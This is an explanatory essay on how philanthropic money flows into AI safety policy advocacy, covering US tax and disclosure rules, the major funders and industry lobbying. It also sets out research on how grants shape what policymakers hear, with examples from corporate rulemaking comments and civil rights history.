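# How philanthropic funding shapes the credibility and content of AI safety policy advocacy

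## Who funds AI safety advocacy and what the law lets them pay for

AI safety policy advocacy is work to persuade lawmakers, officials or the public to adopt rules against severe harm from advanced AI. Advocates worry about harms such as AI-assisted biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. The mildest demands are that developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to a government office. Other advocates want compulsory testing before release, legal liability for damage, or certification of large data centres, and some groups go further and want a moratorium on the most capable systems.

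A few foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of AI safety advocacy. Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The movement grew up in the 2010s around causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and part of it later turned to AI. This connection has become a political issue. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X in September 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, counts groups with ties to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

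### What the money buys

Most of the money goes to research. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, describes its biggest AI safety grant so far in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The grant gives $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Other money pays for public education. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants to others, reports $5.8 million for its own marketing and communications in its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

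Lobbying means asking for a particular legislative outcome. For example, in 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. Election spending supports the candidates who would vote on legislation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports an example from the industry side, in which Building the Future, a group in favour of data centres, spent $400,000 in October 2026 to support Darline Graham in South Carolina.

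US tax rules treat much of what a layperson would call advocacy as research. A message to a legislator counts as lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public counts only if it also urges people to act. A think tank can publish a study concluding that Congress should require safety tests, and count none of it as lobbying, as long as the study sets out the facts fully and does not directly tell readers to contact their representatives.

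### Which legal form may do what

A private foundation usually gets its money from one donor or family. A 20% tax on its lobbying spending, with narrow exceptions, effectively bars it from lobbying. It may give a general-support grant (money the recipient can spend on any part of its work) to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. Its annual tax return is public and lists its large contributors and its grants.

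Public charities, the other main kind of 501(c)(3) organisation, may lobby within limits but may not take part in election campaigns. A charity can elect to follow a formula that lets it spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. Under this formula, a charity with a $10 million budget may spend up to $650,000 on lobbying. Public charities must give the tax authorities the names of their large donors, but they can black out those names in the public copy of the filing.

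A 501(c)(4) social welfare group may lobby without limit on matters related to its purpose, and it may spend on elections as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, and the group generally does not have to disclose their names to the public or the tax authorities. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must report to the Federal Election Commission everyone who gives it more than $200.

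Donors can also give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity. They take the tax deduction when they pay in and later recommend where the money should go, but the sponsor decides. Three large sponsors stopped grants to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, after federal prosecutors indicted it in April 2026 and before any court had ruled. Sponsors held more than $327 billion in 2024 and handle about a quarter of individual giving in the United States, according to Simani's *Wall Street’s Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* (2026).

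### Following $10 million

If a donor who wants stricter AI laws puts $10 million into her own private foundation, which then gives it to a think tank, the public can see both transfers, but only after a long delay. For example, news of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 came out in December 2026.

If she uses a donor-advised fund instead, her name is hidden from the start. The sponsor's tax return will list the $10 million grant to the think tank among thousands of others, with nothing to connect it to her account. The think tank's public return will have the donors' names blacked out. The think tank can spend the money on studies and public education, and up to about $650,000 of it on lobbying, but none of it on a political campaign.

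To fund more lobbying than that, the donor gives up the deduction and pays a 501(c)(4) group directly. The group can spend all $10 million on lobbying. If it employs federal lobbyists, it must report each quarter how much it spent and on which bills, but its supporters stay private. It might also give $3 million to a super PAC, which will report the group as the source of the donation without naming her. The phrase "dark money", which appears in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), refers to groups that spend on elections without disclosing where their money came from.

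If she had given the money to the super PAC herself, voters could have seen her name, though perhaps not before they voted. Building the Future had reported no donations up to 30 September, so whoever paid for its October spending would appear only in a later report.

Whether a donor's name must be disclosed depends on the first organization to receive her money. If that organization may withhold her name, no later filing has to include it.

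The Future of Life Institute took in $45.2 million in contributions in 2025, and one donor accounted for 99% of its revenue. Its auditors record $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, a related body whose board includes the institute's executive director, but they do not record who funded Lightcone. The most likely funder is Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. On its *Finances* page, the institute calls him its largest donor by far and describes his 2021 gift as partly an endowment. Yet the institute held only $5.1 million in net assets at the start of 2025, so any large endowment must be held elsewhere. Buterin's funding of Lightcone is an inference, and confirming it would require Lightcone's own tax return.

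### The main funders

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was first called GiveWell Labs, then Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It began funding AI work early, reportedly giving $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. The new name reflects its wish to direct other donors' money as well. Coefficient Giving reports that more than $200 million of the $1 billion it directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures.

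By its own count, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises rich donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but it made only about $41 million in grants that year, for all causes (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He has also sat on the Future of Life Institute's board since it began, and the institute says he is the only donor who influences its positions.

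A separate group of foundations pays for work on present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and damage to jobs. Ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, have pledged $500 million over five years to a joint effort called Humanity AI, according to Almeida (2026). MacArthur had already made $10 million in related grants, $2 million of it to AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies. The two groups overlap. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, and its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $450,000 for meetings where leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI.

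| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety) | $400M (estimate) | $1B (estimate) |
| Longview Philanthropy (all its causes) | $60M | $350M (estimate) |
| OpenAI Foundation (AI resilience) | none | $250M (estimate) |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M, about $29M of it for AI (estimate) | $20M–$40M |
| Future of Life Institute (all grants to charities) | $27M | no figure |
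| Humanity AI (mostly present harms) | none from the joint fund | $100M (estimate: a fifth of the pledge) |

Some of these figures are rough. The $400 million for Coefficient counts only the grants on its public list. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million covers a narrower set of programmes. Longview's figure for 2026 is double its figure for the first half of the year.

The Next Web reports that Coefficient will give away about $2 billion in 2026 and that roughly half will go to GiveWell's global health charities. The rest is too little to cover both the $1 billion for AI and Coefficient's work on biosecurity and farm animals. The AI figure probably counts commitments in full when Coefficient makes them, even though the money is paid out over several years. For example, a recent $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, runs for three years.

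Nobody reports how much of any row pays for advocacy. The largest grants that Coefficient describes are for technical research.

### Weiss-Blatt's $3 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of what she calls the "AI doom" ecosystem, made the best-known attempt to add up this funding. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2025 she counted hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium, and traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. Sacks used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured, and Open Philanthropy objected.

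In October 2026 she put the total at nearly $3 billion. This sum combines grants that funders have already made, transfers between organisations in the field, and projections of future giving, which should not be added together.

Transfers between organizations inflate funding totals when the same dollar is counted twice. Lightcone gave the Future of Life Institute $45.2 million in 2025, and the institute gave $26.7 million to other charities. Adding both amounts gives $71.9 million, although only $45.2 million came in. Funders also fund each other. Open Philanthropy lists an October 2024 general-support grant of about $16 million to Longview, whose purpose is to direct money to others.

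Projections matter even more because giving is growing so fast. The 2026 total in the table is more than three times the 2025 total, and much of it is extrapolated or depends on plans that a fall in AI share prices could upset. A figure that includes 2026 is therefore a poor measure of what advocates have had to spend so far. Even a total without projections would overstate the money available for changing the law, because most of the identifiable money goes to research.

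Her other claim, that a few donors supply most of the money, is much better supported. Coefficient alone accounts for roughly three quarters of the 2025 column.

### The industry's lobbying

Companies can spend unlimited amounts on lobbying but must report it to Congress every quarter. In the latest reports, which cover July to September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, nearly 60% more than a year before, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). A wider count in Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations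 spent $20 million in the first quarter.

At that rate the 11 companies would spend $80 million in a year, less than a quarter of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. But this comparison understates the industry's political spending and overstates the safety side's. The lobbying reports leave out state capitals, advertising and elections, and AI companies, executives and investors had put more than $180 million into election groups by September, according to Campaign Legal Center. The grants go largely to laboratories and researchers who never meet a legislator. In that one quarter, Meta spent almost six times as much on lobbying as a charity under the spending formula may spend in a year, and more than the Future of Life Institute's whole payroll for 2025.

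The industry also does not lobby as a bloc. Stan reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. By October, according to Hashim and Irwin, super PACs that favour AI safety had also become a major source of election money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". How much philanthropic money ends up in lobbying is harder to establish, because the groups that can lobby without limit can also keep their donors' names private.

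## How a grant changes what policymakers hear

A grant can change what a legislator hears about a bill even if none of the money pays for lobbying. Suppose a foundation wants AI developers to report serious incidents to a government office, and gives $500,000 to a think tank that works on the subject.

The foundation may have selected this think tank because its director already favoured compulsory reporting. The grant changed nobody's mind, but a director across town who thinks such reports are useless got no money, so legislators will hear less from him. The grant also lets the funded director produce more work. She used to write one paper a year on incident reporting, and now she has three analysts and the time to testify.

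Influence means that the grant, or the hope of another, changes what a group's director says or studies. A director who preferred voluntary reporting might come to support compulsory reporting after talking to the foundation's staff every month. Nobody involved need see this as a bribe, and the staff's arguments may have been good. Self-censorship is a form of influence that is even harder to detect. If an analyst finds that compulsory reporting would overwhelm the government office with trivial reports, the director may hold back the finding until the foundation has renewed the grant, even though the foundation never asked her to and may never find out.

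A grant can change a group's views, go to a group that already agrees with the funder, or help such a group produce more work. These look the same from outside because the grantee agrees with its funder in every case. Critics who accuse AI safety groups of saying what their donors want usually mean that the money changed the groups' views. The groups can often reply, truthfully, that they held those views before they received the money. That is a fair answer to the charge, but funders can still change what policymakers hear by choosing which groups to support and helping them produce more.

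### Lobbying as help for allies

Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that money can matter much in politics without changing anyone's opinions, and that lobbying normally works this way. They began with the old puzzle of why lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to buy votes or change minds. The evidence for vote-buying was also weak. In one study they discuss, farm groups raised their contributions by only about $180 to win a vote on the 1985 farm bill.

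In their model, a legislator has to work at an issue to have much effect on it, and her time and staff are scarce. She cares about several issues, some more than others, so she divides a limited budget of effort between, say, AI and everything else. Lobbyists are specialists with more time and expertise on their one issue than she has. A lobbyist who brings her a draft amendment, a policy analysis or a count of likely votes enlarges that budget without changing her preferences.

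Suppose a senator's staff work 100 hours a week and spend 20 of them on AI. A safety group then does 10 hours of AI work that the staff would otherwise have done themselves. If the senator keeps her priorities in the same proportions, as in the model, 22 hours of effort now go to AI and 88 to everything else. The group's 10 hours of work have therefore added only 2 hours to the total effort on AI. If the staff already spent 60 hours on AI, the gain would be 6 hours, which is a good reason to help the most committed ally first.

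Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works like a matching grant. A senator's office can use a lobbyist's draft amendment only if someone on the staff negotiates over it and finds co-sponsors. With the draft in hand, an hour of staff time on AI achieves more, so the senator moves some of her own hours to AI from other issues.

If this is right, lobbyists should help strong allies, especially productive ones such as committee chairs, and leave opponents alone. They should try persuasion mainly when a legislator has no firm view, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. The model also explains why think tanks with no votes or campaign money to offer still get meetings: they bring research the office would otherwise have to do itself. A foundation that pays for this research is indirectly subsidising the legislator.

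The legislator in this example is grateful for the help and works harder for something she believes in, and nobody involved has done anything corrupt. But she works hardest on the causes whose supporters can pay for help, and Hall and Deardorff conclude that "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised."

Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, tested the idea on US tariffs from 1989 to 2016. If lobbying strengthens a legislator, it should also benefit other industries in her district, including those that did no lobbying. They found that industries that share districts with large, lobbying-prone industries do get higher tariffs. An increase of two standard deviations in their measure of this overlap was associated with an increase in tariffs of 17% or 24% of the average, depending on how they measured tariffs. By the same logic, a safety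 group that helps a senator with an AI bill also advances the senator's other goals, which the group's donors may not support.

Ellis and Groll (2019), in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, extend the model to policymakers who are short of resources and act in ways that induce lobbyists to cover the costs. A grant to a think tank may therefore pay for work that a legislator's office sought.

### Five sincere groups

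A funder's selection of grantees weakens the evidence that a policymaker gets from hearing that a group supports a policy, even though every grantee remains honest.

Suppose five groups each study a proposed rule and say sincerely what they think of it. If the rule is good, each group has a 0.7 chance of supporting it, and if the rule is bad, a 0.4 chance. The groups make up their minds separately. A legislator begins with no idea either way, so she puts the probability that the rule is good at 0.5. She asks one group at random, and it supports the rule. Her new probability should be

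0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.64.

Now suppose that a funder who wants the rule looks through all five groups, finds one that supports it and pays for that group to testify. The legislator hears the same words from an equally sincere group. All she has learned, though, is that at least one group in five supports the rule. The chance of that is 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998 if the rule is good and 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.922 if it is bad. Starting again from 0.5, she should believe that the rule is good with probability

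0.998 / (0.998 + 0.922) ≈ 0.52.

If the funder had bribed a group to support the rule regardless of its merits, the answer would be 0.50. Someone who only counts endorsements learns hardly more from a sincere supporter hand-picked by a funder than from a bribed one.

| What the legislator learns | Probability that the rule is good |
|---|---|
| One group, picked at random, supports it | 0.64 |
| A funder found a supporter among the five | 0.52 |
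| Exactly four of the five support it | 0.82 |
| Exactly three of the five support it | 0.57 |
| Exactly one of the five supports it | 0.10 |

The last row shows the worrying case, in which four groups think the rule is bad and only the fifth has the money to testify. A legislator who knows nothing about the funder will end up with 0.64 confidence in the rule, whereas polling all five groups would have lowered it to 0.10.

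A funder can find supporters more easily in a larger field. With twenty groups, the chance of finding at least three that support the rule is 99.6% even if the rule is bad. A legislator who treats those three as independent will put the probability that the rule is good at 0.84, when she should have stayed at about 0.50.

The calculation assumes that the funder would have searched for someone to fund whether or not the rule was good, and that the legislator cannot see who else the funder might have chosen. If she knows about the search, she can correct for it, but a donor who gives through a donor-advised fund or a 501(c)(4) group can keep her from finding out.

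### Endorsements and arguments

Testimony contains reasons as well as conclusions, and a listener can check some of the reasons. If a think tank says that a bill would cover twelve companies, a legislator's staff can count the companies, so it doesn't matter who funded the claim. But the staff can't check a claim that the bill would halve the risk of a catastrophe. They have to rely on the think tank's judgement, so it matters a good deal how this think tank, rather than another, came to be testifying.

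Most policy research falls in between. An expert could in principle rerun a cost estimate, but a legislator's aide with only an afternoon cannot, and the most important choices may lie in the question or the method, as the record of company-funded drug trials suggests. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner used a formal model and the history of medicine to show that industry money can bias a whole research community without corrupting anyone in it. If researchers use different methods and the system rewards merit, a company can fund those whose honest methods happen to suit it, and as those researchers advance, their methods gain influence.

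Checking arguments one by one also fails to show which arguments are missing. A funder can pay for ten true arguments on one side of a question, and all ten will pass the check, but the policymaker still won't have heard the opposing argument that nobody was paid to make. Finding a well-informed opponent does more good than discounting the first speaker for having a funder.

Rival funders can supply that opponent. If, in the example, one funder finds a supporter and another finds an objector, the two endorsements together should leave the legislator at about 0.48, almost where she began. She has learned little from who turned up, but she has heard a case from each side. If those cases can be checked, she may be better off than if she had heard from one group picked at random. This is an argument for foundations to fund AI safety advocacy, given how much the industry spends on its own. The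 argument is weaker for claims that nobody can check, which are common in forecasts about future AI systems.

How much a listener should discount a funded speaker's claims depends on how heavily the listener relies on trust and how large a pool the funder could choose from. The discount need not imply that the speaker is dishonest. It should also apply when funders want something other than money. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) count an author's ideological stakes as a conflict of interest alongside financial ones.

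### "Hall of Mirrors"

The example shows what selection could do. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined what grants do in practice, using data on corporate foundations and US federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. Before a federal agency adopts a regulation, it must normally publish a draft and take public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It then publishes a discussion of those comments with the final rule. Companies and nonprofits both send comments, which the government posts online.

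Companies have good reason to want nonprofits on their side. Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier* describes a study in which Geoff Lorenz of the University of Nebraska examined 4,700 bills in Congress. The variety of interests behind a bill was the best predictor of whether a committee would consider it, ahead of the money spent or the number of groups. When AT&T wanted to merge with T-Mobile, a homeless shelter in Louisiana wrote to the regulator in support. AT&T's foundation had given the shelter money five months before the companies announced the merger. GLAAD, a gay and lesbian rights group, also wrote in support. Its president and six board members resigned after the press reported that it had taken AT&T's money.

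To see whether such cases are typical, the researchers took 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500 and matched 532 of them to charitable foundations, whose tax returns list their grants above $5,000. Of the 981,232 comments by organisations that they collected, 16,008 came from the companies and 52,488 from nonprofits that the foundations had funded at some point. About a tenth of the average company's comments were on rules that a nonprofit it had recently funded also commented on.

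That alone proves little. A drug company gives to health charities, and both comment on health rules. So the researchers compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time. In simplified form, they estimated

C = β × D + (an effect for the pair) + (an effect for the year) + error,

where C is 1 if the two commented on the same rule in a given year and 0 if they did not, and D is 1 if the company's foundation gave the nonprofit money in that year or the year before. The pair effect absorbs any lasting affinity between the two. What remains in β is whether they comment together more often than usual just after a grant.

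A company and a nonprofit were more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had recently given the nonprofit a grant. Across 122 million combinations of company, nonprofit and year, the two commented on the same rule 0.175% of the time. A recent grant added 0.133 percentage points, a 76% rise. In a stricter version, which also allows for a company or nonprofit having an unusually busy year, the rise was 46%. The strictest test found no link with grants made the year after the comments, so the companies do not seem to have been paying for favours afterwards.

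The 76% can mislead because it is measured against a tiny starting rate. Most of those 122 million combinations match a company with a nonprofit it had nothing to do with. In the simplest regression, which makes no allowance for affinity, pairs with a recent grant commented together about 1.3% of the time. Against that rate, 0.133 percentage points is a rise of only about 11%. The same regression gives a raw link of 1.167 points, but nearly nine tenths of it disappears once each pair is compared only with itself. Much of the lost portion must reflect companies choosing nonprofits with similar interests. Some of it could be influence that this method cannot detect, because a nonprofit that gets a grant every year has no year without one for comparison.

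#### What the comments contained

The researchers then tested whether the grants changed the text of the comments. They measured how similar a company's and a nonprofit's comments on the same rule were by comparing the words they used, giving rare words more weight. After a recent grant, the comments were more similar by 4.7% of a standard deviation, controlling separately for each company's and each nonprofit's habits. When the researchers compared the same pair with and without a recent grant, the increase was 6.1% of a standard deviation, but this estimate was very uncertain and significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold.

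Comments with similar wording can take opposite positions, so the researchers also scored how negative each comment was. Grants had no measurable effect on how closely the two comments matched in tone. The researchers take this as evidence that companies were not systematically funding people who argued against them. The finding is also a reason for caution about the text result, because a nonprofit that had adopted its donor's position might be expected to move closer in tone as well.

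Agencies did seem to pay attention. When a recently funded nonprofit had commented on the same rule as its corporate donor, the agency's published discussion was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. In agencies that often name commenters, the company's name came up 33% more often. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency barely changed these results. However, the results cover only the agency's discussion, and an agency can discuss an argument at length before rejecting it. The companies may also have communicated with the agency in ways that left no record.

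#### For sale, or just better funded?

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for this. In the "comments-for-sale" explanation, nonprofits change what they tell the regulator in return for money. In the "comments facilitation" explanation, a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it on the rule, and its grant enables them to take part.

They doubt the second reading, because the company would have to spot each moment of agreement as it arose and time its grant to match. This is a fair objection, but companies employ people in Washington to do roughly that, and a nonprofit can easily tell a donor what it plans to work on next year. The paper's strongest result is that nonprofits comment more after a grant, which is what facilitation would produce. The evidence that the content of their comments changes is much weaker.

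A regulator who does not know about the grant can go wrong under either reading, because she will treat the nonprofit's decision to comment as independent evidence, as the legislator in the five-group example did. Raymond Fisman, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review to imagine "an entirely well-meaning regulator trying to separate expert advice from bias".

One example shows how hard it is to tell whether a grant influenced a group's advocacy or the group and its funder agreed for other reasons. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to widen access to housing and credit for minorities. The next year, both objected to a proposed rule on mortgage lending, arguing that it would shut out borrowers who could not afford a large down payment. The institute told Chicago Booth that funding had never influenced its advocacy, and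 that when banks' comments resemble its own, this is a sign that it has persuaded the banks. That is possible, since a group for low-income homebuyers has its own reasons to oppose large down payments.

Other cases are clearer. The 2021 paper recounts how the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, took $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light and filed comments copied from the company's lobbying material. The branch's director later said it had to support the utilities if it wanted the money. In St. Louis, the coal company Peabody stopped funding another NAACP branch that had criticised coal to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the NAACP, the company explained, "We only give money to our friends." Any other branch that heard about this had a reason to keep quiet about coal, and a database of comments would not show that silence. These cases came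 to light through lawsuits and through journalists and campaigners looking for scandals, so they show that influence happens but not how often.

Silence is difficult to study for the same reason. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018), in the working-paper version of *Hall of Mirrors*, tried to test for "hush money" by looking at where the link between grants and comments was weakest. If companies were paying critics to stay quiet, the link should be weak on the subjects a nonprofit usually comments on, but it was strongest there. The researchers call this result suggestive, and it cannot rule out that some groups stayed silent.

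### Grants that follow committee seats

Companies can also use charity to please politicians directly. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2019) traced grants from the same kind of corporate foundation. When a member of Congress gained a seat on a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. Donations from the company's political action committee followed the same pattern. When a member left Congress, charitable giving to the district fell temporarily. A nonprofit with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to get a corporate grant as a similar nonprofit without one.

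The researchers estimated how much corporate charity is political by comparing how strongly campaign donations and charitable grants respond to committee assignments. The elasticity was 0.636 for campaign donations and 0.042 for grants. If campaign donations are entirely political, the ratio of the two gives the political share of charity, about 6.6%. Applied to the $18 billion that US companies gave in 2014, this comes to $1.2 billion, or 2.5 times what their political action committees gave to candidates. The method assumes that a committee seat raises the value of both kinds of giving to the company by the same proportion. If a seat raised the value of a campaign donation twice as much as that of a grant, the political share would double to 13.2%. The estimate is rough, but under either assumption most corporate giving had no political purpose that the researchers could detect.

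### Donors without a product to defend

It is unclear how much of this evidence applies to AI safety foundations. Most have no drilling permit or merger at stake, although some of their donors own shares in AI companies.

Selection applies fully to AI safety, since it requires only that a funder have preferences and a choice of grantees. The effect on output applies too. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI is far larger than the corporate grants in the 2018 version, where nonprofits that commented alongside a donor received about $207,000 each over two years. The pressure to self-censor could also be stronger in AI safety. A hospital charity can survive losing one company's donation, but the Future of Life Institute got nearly all its 2025 revenue from one donor. But a group that a donor chose for its convictions may have less to hold back.

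The corporate tactic of funding a food bank in a committee chair's district probably does not carry over to AI safety. Policymakers also know roughly what a group with "AI Safety" in its name will want, whereas a regulator has no reason to suspect that a homeless shelter's opinion on a telecoms merger has anything to do with AT&T. But a legislator may well miss that five AI safety groups have the same funder.

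The donor's motive also matters. An oil company will oppose a costly regulation whether or not the public would benefit, so a regulator learns nothing about the merits from its support for a nonprofit that agrees with it. A foundation might have studied the question and been willing to take the other side. Suppose its judgement is as good as that of any group in the example, so it backs good rules with probability 0.7 and bad ones with probability 0.4. If its grants then produce three supporters from a field of twenty groups, the legislator should put the probability that the rule is good at about 0.64, the same as if she had heard from one group picked at random. Three independent groups would justify 0.84. The foundation's opinion counts as much as one group's, and its grantees add almost nothing to it unless they bring arguments she can check.

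A donor who would back nearly any restriction on AI is no more informative in this respect than the oil company, because people can be as attached to a cause as to making money.

The 76% and the other estimates should be applied only to the corporations they describe. In the 2021 study, nonprofits that do research or policy work, as most AI safety grantees do, commented more than others. A grant seemed to make less difference to whether they commented, but that result was marginal at best. Repeating the study on AI safety grants would be hard because the method needs donors who state their own position on individual rules, as Boeing did on 1,174 of them, and grants that start and stop. Researchers would have neither with a foundation that leaves commenting to its grantees and gives them general support for years at a time.

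## Which groups and tactics receive money

Channelling occurs when funding steers a movement towards the organisations and tactics that receive it. It can occur even when a funder lets every grantee say what it likes.

Suppose ten groups want AI laws, and each raises $1 million a year from its members. Five lobby quietly for modest rules, and five campaign in public for strict ones. A foundation thinks public campaigns are too risky, so it splits $10 million among the five quiet groups. Those groups now have $15 million of the movement's $20 million. The share of money supporting modest demands has risen from half to three quarters, even though no group has changed its position or lost funding.

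The later steps take longer. One campaigning group can't match the salaries the quiet groups now offer, so it loses its best people and closes. Another rewrites its plans as quiet policy work and wins a $2 million grant. There are now six quiet groups, with $18 million of the $21 million total. A legislator who hears from groups in proportion to their budgets will hear modest demands six times out of seven, up from half the time. Most of this change came from which groups got funded and survived. The money influenced only the group that rewrote its plans.

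The foundation may still have been right, because strict campaigns might have failed anyway. But large US foundations tend to share its preferences. An essay in HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) describes them as favouring incremental change, expertise and persuading elites over mass engagement.

### Militants and moderates in the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines asked whether militant civil rights groups had hurt or helped moderate ones. In *Radical Flank Effects*, he defines these effects as the ways radicals' actions harm or benefit moderates' reputation and effectiveness. Militants may provoke a backlash against the whole movement, or they may make moderates seem like the people to negotiate with.

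Haines tested whether militancy brought money to moderate civil rights groups, using the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970. As Morgan (1990) recounts in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, the moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total jumped in the 1960s. The two most radical groups in the sample lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that militancy had brought money to the moderates. Morgan points out that 46% of the income data was estimated or missing, and that Haines left out the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, whose growing appeal was part of Haines's argument. Donors may also have become more supportive of civil rights for other reasons. If Haines is right, his result is compatible with channelling, because militants increased the movement's income and moderates received most of the gain.

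In 1986, the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper reports of Black protest with funding records. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, summarises their findings. Protest came first and funding followed. Funders favoured moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and gave less after 1973, when disruption had died down. Yet some knowingly supported militants, and the grants did not seem to distract the movement from Black Power. The slides also cite research on professionalisation, which found that groups with paid staff survive lean years better but tend to adopt more conventional tactics.

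In AI safety, by contrast, large grants arrived before any mass protest, so funders had no popular movement to moderate. They had more say over which groups existed.

### The Garland Fund

Scholars still argue over the $100,000 that the American Fund for Public Service promised the NAACP in 1930 for lawsuits against segregation. Left-wing activists ran the fund, which had received about $1 million from Charles Garland, a young heir who disapproved of private property. The legal campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools.

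Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the Fund captured the NAACP's agenda and moved it from lynching to education. She coded the subjects in the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence received more attention than education, labour or voting in every year up to 1931, and then attention to education rose sharply.

She also traces how the grant took shape. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the only Black member of the Fund's board, recommended five uses for its money, with work against lynching first and school funding last. In May 1929 the Fund stopped taking applications and decided to pay only for projects that its own directors or committees sponsored. That autumn a committee that included Johnson proposed a campaign costing about $300,000, of which $10,000, the smallest item, was for work against lynching. The $100,000 plan of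 1930 included no money for that work.

Francis's best evidence is a set of letters from March 1930. Morris Ernst, a lawyer on the Fund's board, was pressing Walter White of the NAACP for a proposal. White replied that if Ernst would say specifically what he wanted, "I will give you what you want." He later sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested, adding that he had "no pride of authorship". White could hardly refuse, since no foundation or donor of $1,000 or more had supported the NAACP before the Fund did.

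John Fabian Witt, a Yale historian who has written a book about the Fund, reads the episode differently. He notes in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022) that the stock market crash cut the grant to barely $30,000, that the litigation campaign took 3% of the Fund's money over its life, and that the Fund's first grant to the NAACP had paid for anti-lynching work. He adds in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025) that the lawsuits were meant to help Black workers organise, by educating them and protecting them from violence. Replying to Francis in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), he calls the relationship "neither capture nor cooptation" and says the Fund and the groups around it changed one another.

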